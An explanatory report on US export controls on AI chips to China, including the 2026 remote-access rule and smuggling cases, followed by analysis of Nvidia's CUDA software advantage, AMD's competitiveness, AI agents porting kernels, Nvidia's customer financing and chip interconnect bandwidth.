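The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives almost the same score.

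BIS also divides the score by the chip's area in square millimeters to get its performance density. Under the 2023 thresholds, a data center chip needs a license for China if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers some less dense chips that score 2,400 or more. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the limit by linking many small chips that each score below it.

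| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just above 4,800 (2022) |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just below 2,400 (2023) |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Below 21,000 (January 2026) |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Just below 21,000 (January 2026) |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Well above 21,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limit. In January 2026, BIS instead fitted a limit to an existing chip, setting it just above the specifications of one that AMD already sold.

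### Four years of changing rules

- October 2022: BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Weeks earlier, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but lost little or none of their speed at AI arithmetic.
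- October 2023: BIS replaced the test of link speed with performance density, which caught both chips. It also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Most of the added countries got a presumption of approval, but Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) withheld it from local companies with Chinese parents.
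- 2025: In January the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also began to require licenses for the H20 in April, promised in July to grant them, and in August agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue.
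- January 2026: BIS ended its presumption of denial for the H200 and weaker chips and began to judge applications case by case.
- November 2026: BIS required licenses for chips in overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The January rule set many conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

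Few of the AI chips that the American administration has cleared for China seem to have reached Chinese data centers. A House committee says that the administration cleared about 900,000 for Chinese technology companies despite concerns at the Pentagon, according to Business Today. But The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China even though it has some licenses. Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. The two totals may not cover the same chips, so subtracting one from the other does not reliably show how many entered China.

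### Why the control moved to the renter

A Chinese company that cannot buy accelerators can rent them. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and lets ByteDance train models on them over the internet, no chip goes to China. BIS told companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

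Chinese companies were already renting a lot of computing capacity by January 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centers in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. That May, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use, but it did not require a license for the rental itself.

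The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The same limit applies to Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

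Twelve million points is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is also about 330 of the newer B200s, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. That is tiny compared with a modern AI campus, but enough to train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which perform this kind of arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 750 of these chips.

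A Chinese company would struggle to train one large model by renting a little from many data centers to stay under the limit. BIS adds together the capacity of linked sites that share work, and sites without such links are of little use for that training. At 758 chips per site, the company would need about 1,300 separate data centers to rent a million H100s.

BIS will judge license applications case by case, so the effect on Chinese companies will depend on how many it approves. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok. This exemption will be hard to police because an operator could use the same chips to train a language model without moving them.

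### What cloud companies have to do

Exporters traditionally check a buyer before a sale. The November rule also requires checks on what happens to the chips afterwards. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever controls the chips needs a license even if someone else imported them.

Data centers therefore have to trace each customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent company and look for intermediaries. A Singaporean startup that trains a model for a Chinese company counts toward the limit, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If a data center will not show its supplier enough evidence of these checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote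 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Any data center that was already serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report each month which chips went where.

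Lenders have become cautious too. The Straits Times reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia chips have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS asked Congress for a Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clear authority over rented computing, but the bill has not passed. BIS also maintains that its older rules already covered any data center where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it has told companies that broke those rules to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past deals as "significant but contestable". A cloud company with a large Chinese customer may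 be reluctant to challenge those claims in court.

Controlling who rents chips, rather than who buys them, has an advantage for Washington because the operator can monitor a customer throughout a rental of months or years and cut it off at any time, much as SWIFT can with a bank. After a chip is sold, the seller may never learn where it ends up.

### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

The investment bank Jefferies estimates that as many as 240,000 Nvidia AI chips may have reached China illegally since 2024, according to Business Today, which does not explain how the bank arrived at the figure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Such estimates are uncertain because researchers have to piece them together from news reports, online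 listings and gaps in trade data.

The best-known case of suspected diversion is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company spun off in 2023 from a Chinese gaming business. It and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that Megaspeed rented about 86,000 chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. The two figures are roughly consistent, since they imply about $53,000 per chip, which is plausible for complete servers.

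American authorities opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026. They now need a license for anything covered by American export rules, which BIS will normally refuse. In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

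Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will have no effect because BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). In his view, the company could still buy chips made abroad. That seems too strong, because the listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the November rule already requires a license for advanced chips. But if McGuire is right that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule, it would judge those license applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

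Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over a scandal connected with Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The board has since created a committee to oversee export compliance, so Nvidia will probably check its Asian customers more strictly.

### How much computing power China could lose

Rental matters much more than smuggling. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated in The Straits Times that overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, IFP projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

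If one million H100s are 30 percent of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million, including 2.3 million at home. To replace the 2.8 million they expected to rent by the end of 2027, they would have to more than double their domestic capacity, in addition to any growth they had already planned. This calculation is rough because it combines two organizations' estimates.

The companies expect delays. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors on November 18 that less access to advanced computing could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for building data centers. These statements deserve some weight because executives rarely volunteer bad news on earnings calls, but they are still forecasts, since existing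 rentals can continue until February.

Large companies should cope better with the controls than small ones. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu bought a lot of hardware early. Startups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from those rivals, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank.

### Chips made in China

Chinese chipmakers cannot fill the gap quickly. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, and Ho says buyers such as DeepSeek have to wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Cambricon have all designed respectable accelerators, but manufacturing is the main obstacle because SMIC has to make them without EUV machines. Memory is also scarce.

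Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to choose a low number. Bloomberg's figure for 2026 is a plan.

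Huawei's 910C is rated at about 12,500 TPP, or 79 percent of an H100. Even if Huawei met its plan, 600,000 of them would equal only about 470,000 H100s. IFP expected Chinese companies to add almost four times as much rented capacity in 2027 alone. Other Chinese companies make accelerators, but most compete for the same advanced production lines.

Linking many weaker chips, as Huawei does in its 384-chip CloudMatrix system, uses up scarce chips even faster. Wang adds that each system costs $8 million, too much for smaller developers.

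### What supporters and critics predicted

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is now the main limit on Chinese AI, and some Chinese developers agree. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, expects the November rule to help protect America's lead, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He also insists that the most advanced American chips are not for sale to China, which is compatible with selling the H200 there only because better chips now exist.

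Critics say the controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Companies that would have bought from Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips instead, and the revenue funds better ones. Once these companies have moved their software and data centers to Chinese hardware, Washington can no longer threaten to cut them off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a version of this argument, saying the United States should get China "addicted" to American chips.

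Both sides can point to predictions that came true:

| Prediction | Made by | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers will run short of computing power | Supporters | Correct: long waits for chips, and warnings from Tencent and Alibaba |
| America's lead in AI models will grow | Supporters | No clear sign of it |
| Chinese companies will find ways around the rules | Critics | Correct: smuggling and large rentals abroad |
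| Nvidia will lose much of the Chinese market | Critics | Correct: its share fell to 55 percent in 2025 |
| Chinese chips will soon replace Nvidia's | Some critics | Not so far: Chinese factories are nearly full |

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag seems to weaken the case for the controls, but Chinese developers trained many of those models on chips they rented abroad or bought legally before a rule changed, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. Comparing only the best models also leaves out another effect of scarcity, having too few chips to serve many users or run many experiments. Still, supporters of the controls cannot prove that the lag would have been shorter without them.

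It is doubtful that China would have stayed dependent on Nvidia if Washington had kept allowing sales, which weakens the critics' account of the company's decline. Huawei launched its first Ascend accelerators before the 2022 controls, and Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for years. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing held up the shipments. The controls probably did make Beijing more determined. A Chinese government adviser told The Straits Times that his side sees the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves".

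Fishman argues that the right policy depends on its goal. If the United States wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, it should let China become more dependent on American chips and keep the threat of a cutoff in reserve. If it wants to weaken China before a war, it should cut off the chips now. In 2026 the United States tried to do both, first by licensing H200 sales to China and then by restricting rentals of computing power. Fishman also warns that tightening controls gradually gives the target time to adapt. Nvidia redesigned its chips after the first two rounds of controls, and Chinese companies turned to rentals as direct purchases became harder.

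The cost to the United States has so far been bearable. Sales to China, including Hong Kong, brought Nvidia $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. As long as packaging and memory are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of what it would have sent to China to other buyers. The controls therefore pass Fishman's test of asymmetry for now, but they will cost the United States more if supply catches up with demand.

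But American leverage has probably shrunk. Huang has said that Nvidia once had 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of 2, losing a supplier with that share would multiply the cost of the input by 20, while losing one with 55 percent would multiply it by only 2.2. The 2.2 figure is too low for the next year or two, because SMIC has almost no spare capacity. How long SMIC remains short of capacity depends heavily on whether it can keep buying and servicing foreign chipmaking tools.

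## Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA

A company that replaces its Nvidia accelerators with another maker's also has to replace much of the software that runs on them, because most of it relies on CUDA, a programming platform that works only on Nvidia's chips. The OECD considers CUDA the de facto industry standard, and people in the industry call it Nvidia's moat. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, when its chips were used mainly for video game graphics. Ian Buck, who led its development, says in Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* that the platform cost billions and made no money for ten years.

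### From a line of Python to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A researcher can multiply two matrices with one line of Python, C = A @ B. On an Nvidia accelerator, that line sets off these steps:

1. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers build their models, checks which kind of chip holds the matrices. It then chooses a matching version of the operation from a list of more than 900.
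2. PyTorch hands the job to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, as *CuTeGen* (2026) explains. The library contains many kernels, which are small programs that run on the accelerator itself, and selects one that suits the size of the matrices.
3. If no library covers an operation, somebody has to write a new kernel. Programmers can use CUDA's version of C++ or a simpler language such as Triton, which also works on other makers' chips. A compiler turns the kernel into machine instructions.
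4. CUDA's driver loads the kernel onto the chip, where thousands of threads each compute a small part of C.

On an Nvidia chip, CUDA supplies nearly everything below PyTorch, but the researcher's line of code does not refer to it. On an AMD chip, the same line calls libraries from AMD's platform, ROCm. On Google's TPUs, a compiler called XLA translates the program.

The choice of kernel matters because fetching numbers from memory takes much longer than multiplying them. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. For n = 8,192 that is 1.1 trillion, which Nvidia's B200 could in theory finish in 0.5 milliseconds. A naive kernel fetches a whole row and a whole column for every number in the result, or 2n³ numbers in total. A tuned kernel works on square tiles of the result instead. If a tile is T numbers wide, the kernel uses each number it fetches T times, so it fetches only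 2n³/T. With two bytes per number and the B200's bandwidth of 8 TB a second, the difference is enormous:

| Method | Data fetched | Time to fetch it |
|---|---|---|
| No tiles | 2.2 TB | 275 ms |
| Tiles 128 wide | 17 GB | 2.1 ms |
| Tiles 256 wide | 8.6 GB | 1.1 ms |

Engineers close the remaining gap by ordering the tiles so that many of the numbers are already in the chip's cache, a small, fast memory. The best tile size and order depend on the chip, so a kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips can produce correct results on AMD's but run slowly.

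### What a rival has to reproduce

The CUDA language is relatively easy to replace. AMD's version, HIP, closely resembles it, and AMD's HIPify tool converts CUDA code to HIP. The libraries are harder to replace because Nvidia has more than 1,000 of them, for purposes as varied as processing images and predicting the shapes of proteins. Nvidia has also kept old code working. Buck says a program written for the first version of CUDA still runs on the newest chips.

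A single missing software function can limit how a chip is used. AI services often move stored conversations from an accelerator's memory to the server's ordinary memory. Until a recent release, ROCm lacked a function for grouping these transfers, so a popular program for running models had to make them one at a time on AMD's chips. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, attribute AMD's limited use of the technique to this missing function.

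Programmers also need tools to find out why a kernel is slow or wrong. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested kernels on six makes of chip. They could inspect low-level records of what a chip had done only for Nvidia's chips, because the other platforms had no equivalent tool.

AMD has also had trouble testing its software. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers have less than a tenth as much stable computing capacity for development as Nvidia's. Microsoft dropped AMD's accelerators after one generation, partly because of poor software, and skipped the next two. It has now decided to return to them, which suggests that AMD's software has improved a lot.

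CUDA has some advantages that a rival cannot buy. Universities have taught it for years, and companies and laboratories have large collections of CUDA code that they do not want to rewrite.

### What Nvidia's license forbids

A translation layer lets a program compiled for Nvidia's chips run on another company's chips without its source code. ZLUDA, an open-source project, does this for CUDA programs. Nvidia's license, the *EULA* (2026), bars users from reverse engineering the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' hardware. Nvidia also licenses the toolkit only for developing applications that run on systems with its own GPUs.

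Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that Nvidia added the translation clause to the license files it installs with CUDA 11.6, and names ZLUDA and some Chinese chipmakers as the likely targets. The clause doesn't stop programmers, who own the applications they write, from converting their own source code with HIPify or compiling it with another company's tools. It therefore matters most for old or commercial programs whose source code the user doesn't have. It's unclear how far courts would enforce the clause, since European law, for example, protects some reverse engineering that makes programs work together.

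Nvidia can end the license if it decides to stop providing the software in a particular country. Copies already installed there would probably keep working for a while, so ending the license is a weaker threat than refusing to sell chips.

### The hardware lottery

Nvidia's position may also depend on which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at matrix multiplication, and the field largely ignored neural networks for decades. Then researchers discovered that graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video games, were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores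 to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worries that specialized chips make unusual ideas harder to try. Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. This suggests a loop in which researchers design models for GPUs, chipmakers tune the next GPUs for those models, and other designs fall further behind. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, the design behind most language models, and warns that researchers may neglect alternatives that lack efficient hardware.

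Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5 is a counterexample to the strong version of this loop, in which tuning for standard transformers makes Nvidia's chips bad at everything else. Some of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method whose stored state stays the same size instead of growing with the conversation as a KV cache does. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 still gave 12 times as much performance per dollar on Qwen3.5 as the older H100.

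Model designers have also stopped using all of a network's weights for every example, a habit that once suited the hardware and that Hooker described as typical in 2020. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time, about 3 percent. Using only some of the weights makes the work less regular and harder to spread over many chips, but developers adopted the method because it saves so much arithmetic. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can steer hardware too, by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are common.

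A weaker version of the loop is consistent with these cases. Both models still consist largely of matrix multiplications, and researchers at Nvidia helped invent Gated DeltaNet. An idea that cannot use matrix multiplication would face the same trouble as capsule networks. But reliance on matrix multiplication favors every company that makes chips for it, including Google, Amazon and AMD. It may even help them catch up with Nvidia, because a rival can serve most of the market by tuning kernels for a few popular models.

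### How well AMD's chips compete

The research firm SemiAnalysis tests this directly. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues replayed recordings of 393 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on more than 1,000 accelerators. They compared AMD's MI355X with several Nvidia chips, using the open-source model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang, and AMD's own program, ATOM.

| Model | Software | Result |
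|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | ATOM on AMD, vLLM on Nvidia's 72-chip rack | AMD better per dollar when replies take 40 to 60 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang on AMD, vLLM on Nvidia's B200 | Equal per dollar until August 21, then Nvidia ahead |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens a second per user |
| Qwen3.5 | SGLang on both | Nvidia over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user |

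Hardware alone cannot explain a range this wide. The result for DeepSeek changed in August because programmers improved vLLM, while the chips stayed the same. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out that Nvidia's own older chips also do badly on Kimi K3, because nobody has written tuned kernels for them. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* finds that AMD falls behind when a chip serves many users at once, even though its MI355X has 1.5 times as much memory as Nvidia's B200.

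Lock-in cannot explain most of these gaps either. A customer who runs an open-weight model with SGLang has written no CUDA code and could move to AMD fairly easily, but would get a much worse product in two of these four comparisons. Nvidia's advantage in those two is the quality of its product, including the software. Lock-in keeps a buyer on Nvidia even when a rival is as good or better for the price, and it mainly affects organizations with a lot of their own CUDA code.

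The two are connected, though, because outside programmers usually tune their software first for the chips most people have. AMD's best results rely on ATOM, which most AI developers avoid in production because it lacks features they need.

The August tests did not cover TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, though SemiAnalysis planned to add TPUs by the end of the year. For now, the best evidence about these chips is who uses them. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs and Trainium as well as on Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. TPUs can now run PyTorch models directly, and Meta uses them in production. These companies wouldn't put their main products on chips that didn't work well. But their choices are weak evidence about price or speed, since Google has its own reasons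 to use TPUs and other buyers may be unable to get enough Nvidia chips.

### Can AI agents do the porting?

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had got Claude running on AMD's MI355X chip in about three days, with almost no human help. The company estimated that such work used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months. If other companies can repeat this, Nvidia will lose much of the protection CUDA gives it against competitors.

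According to a footnote, the three days cover only one model and only the first stage of its work, in which it processes the user's text before replying. Anthropic called the performance "useful" but did not compare it with Nvidia's, and it made the claim while selling shares. But Philippe Tillet, who works on kernels at OpenAI, gave a similar account in July. He said a single engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's new Helios racks.

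Published tests are less encouraging, though they use older models. Zang and colleagues asked agents to rewrite 210 operations as Triton kernels within 30 minutes each. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, did best on an Nvidia A100:

| Source of the operations | Correct | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 0.86 times |
| vLLM | 68% | 1.02 times |
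| cuBLAS | 94% | 0.51 times |

The agent could usually reproduce what Nvidia's matrix library does, but its kernels ran at only half the library's speed. If matrix multiplication takes twice as long, a developer needs up to twice as many accelerators, which costs far more than hiring engineers to fix the kernels. In *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), some agents got good results on matrix multiplication by calling cuBLAS instead of writing a kernel, but this works only on Nvidia's chips.

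AI models do worse on other makes of chip. One specialized agent got 87 percent of the PyTorch operations right on Nvidia's hardware but 25 percent on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. On AMD's platform, GPT-5 translated PyTorch operations correctly in 24 percent of cases, according to *AMDKernelVault* (2026). A much smaller model reached 34 percent after training on AMD code, so the difficulty is probably partly due to AI models being trained on far more CUDA than HIP. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a current model would very likely do better.

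The agents are cheap to run. In Zang and colleagues' study, the specialized agents used about 5 million tokens for each operation they got right, which comes to about $7 at the study's average price of roughly $20,000 for 15 billion tokens. A developer can therefore afford many failed attempts as long as it can reliably recognize a good one.

To do that, it needs chips to test on. Shan and colleagues call this a serious problem for AMD, because one engineer may now run dozens of agents that each need accelerators. AMD does have one advantage, which is that its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read them. It has also introduced ROCm.ai, which teaches popular coding agents how its platform works.

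Nvidia's executives argue that agents strengthen CUDA. Buck says agents also write and improve CUDA code, and Jensen Huang says nobody knows Nvidia's chips better than Nvidia does. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right that agents will improve Nvidia's software as well as its rivals'. Agents should narrow the gap most where rivals have lacked engineers, and this shortage seems to account for much of AMD's disadvantage.

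### Which buyers can leave

Moving software to a new chip has a large fixed cost, while the savings grow with the number of chips. If the move takes 30 engineers nine months, and each costs $500,000 a year, the total is about $11 million. If the alternative chips are 20 percent cheaper for the same work, the buyer breaks even after replacing about $56 million of Nvidia hardware, or about 1,900 accelerators at $30,000 each. On these assumptions, a developer filling a one-gigawatt site with 500,000 accelerators would save about $3 billion, while a university with 200 would lose about $10 million.

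If agents cut the cost of porting by 90%, the break-even point falls to about 190 accelerators. But that cost recurs. AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so programmers have to rewrite and retest many kernels.

Large buyers also get better terms, which small customers are not offered. Shan and colleagues estimate that the stock options AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta could be worth about 105 percent of what they pay for its chips, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and they buy enough. Google and Amazon can design their own accelerators, but they have mostly offered these chips through their own clouds. A startup that moves from Nvidia to Google's TPUs may therefore end up depending on Google.

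CUDA restricts the smallest customers least. A company that pays OpenAI or Anthropic for each request does not work with CUDA directly and may not know which chips process its requests. Mid-sized buyers have the fewest options. They include universities, engineering firms and smaller AI developers that have their own CUDA code but too few chips to justify porting it to other hardware.

Cheaper porting of CUDA software could weaken Nvidia's power even if the company's market share stayed the same, because it raises the elasticity of substitution in Clayton and colleagues' formula. The effect will be smaller until AMD, Google and Amazon can get more packaging and memory, because they need both to make more chips for customers to switch to.

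### Financing the customers

Nvidia also uses its money to keep buyers. Jefferies counted $61 billion in equity investments and $164.5 billion in lease guarantees and cloud backstops in November 2026, according to Business Today. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* lists $108.5 billion in guarantees and $56 billion in agreements to rent cloud capacity and data centers, which add up to the same $164.5 billion. One guarantee, for a data center lease in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, accounts for $105 billion of that total. These are maximum amounts, and Nvidia would pay them in full only if things went very badly.

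The guarantees help customers who could not otherwise borrow cheaply. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, yielded 15.7 percent in November. A similar company that could borrow at 8 percent with Nvidia's backing would save $77 million a year on a $1 billion loan. A rival chipmaker without Nvidia's cash would need to offer a large discount to match that saving. Nvidia has also agreed to act as a customer of last resort for two Australian cloud companies in exchange for a share of their revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom*.

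Critics call this circular, because Nvidia's money comes back to it as chip sales. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, replied in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off ‘Circular Financing’ Fears After Massive Sales Beat* that AI developers are growing faster than their credit allows and that Nvidia's risk is limited. She seems to have been more cautious in private, and reportedly halved Nvidia's commitment to the Ohio project before the company signed. Hindustan Times compares Nvidia to Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to weak customers during the dot-com boom and suffered badly for it. In a downturn, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay its customers' bills at the same time.

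Companies that Nvidia invests in do not always use only its chips. Nvidia and AMD are among seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it goes public, and Anthropic uses four makes of accelerator.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models and maintains widely used software for running them. That software also supports AMD's chips, TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing this support, by making sure that new models work on its own chips first. Most of the models have licenses that allow developers to copy them to another site, but many small teams use whatever works by default. The change would have little effect on large developers that write their own software.

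## The links that join chips into one machine

A developer that stops using Nvidia has to replace Nvidia's links and switches as well as its accelerators and software. Training a frontier model on one chip would take centuries, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. According to the OECD, these chips exchange data continuously. If the links are slow, expensive accelerators sit idle waiting for data.

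### Averaging gradients over 72 chips

In the simplest form of multi-chip training, each chip has its own copy of the model and works through different examples. It computes a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how to change that weight to reduce the model's errors. The chips have to average their gradients before they update the weights, so that the copies stay identical. They do this at every step, and a long training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

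A model with 70 billion weights has 140 GB of gradients, at two bytes each. If 71 chips sent theirs to a 72nd, that chip would have to receive almost 10 TB. At 900 GB a second this would take 11 seconds, and sending the averages back would take as long again. The ring method divides the work equally instead:

1. Each chip splits its gradients into 72 blocks of 1.94 GB.
2. Each chip sends a block to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After 71 rounds, every chip has the finished total for one block.
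3. The chips pass the finished blocks around the ring for another 71 rounds, until all of them have everything.

For N chips, the time is

time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of gradients / link speed

With 72 chips, each one sends 276 GB.

| Link | Speed in each direction | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6, Nvidia's newest link | 1,800 GB/s | 0.15 seconds |
| NVLink 5 | 900 GB/s | 0.31 seconds |
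| 800-gigabit network adapter | 100 GB/s | 2.8 seconds |
| 400-gigabit network adapter | 50 GB/s | 5.5 seconds |

Chipmakers usually add the bandwidth in both directions together, so Nvidia advertises NVLink 5 at 1.8 TB a second. The formula leaves out the short fixed delay in each round, which hardly matters for blocks this large. One Blackwell accelerator cannot hold a full copy of this model's weights and gradients, so real systems have to divide them among the chips, which can raise the traffic by up to half.

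Some switches can do the adding themselves. Each chip then sends its gradients once and receives the total once, which roughly halves the time.

Training software also runs much of the exchange during the calculation. A chip computes the gradients of the model's last layer first, so it can send those while it works on the earlier layers. If the gradients take 4 seconds to compute, an exchange of 0.3 seconds adds almost no time, while one of 5.5 seconds leaves the chips idle for at least 1.5 seconds per step. Adding chips makes the wait longer. If a developer uses 720 chips for the same batch of examples, each has a tenth of the work and finishes in 0.4 seconds, but a single ring over the 50 GB/s links still takes 5.6 seconds.

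### Scale-up and scale-out links

AI clusters usually combine two kinds of link. Scale-up links let each accelerator read and write the others' memory, and they mostly run over short copper cables inside one rack. Scale-out links connect racks through network adapters and optical fiber, often at a tenth of the speed or less.

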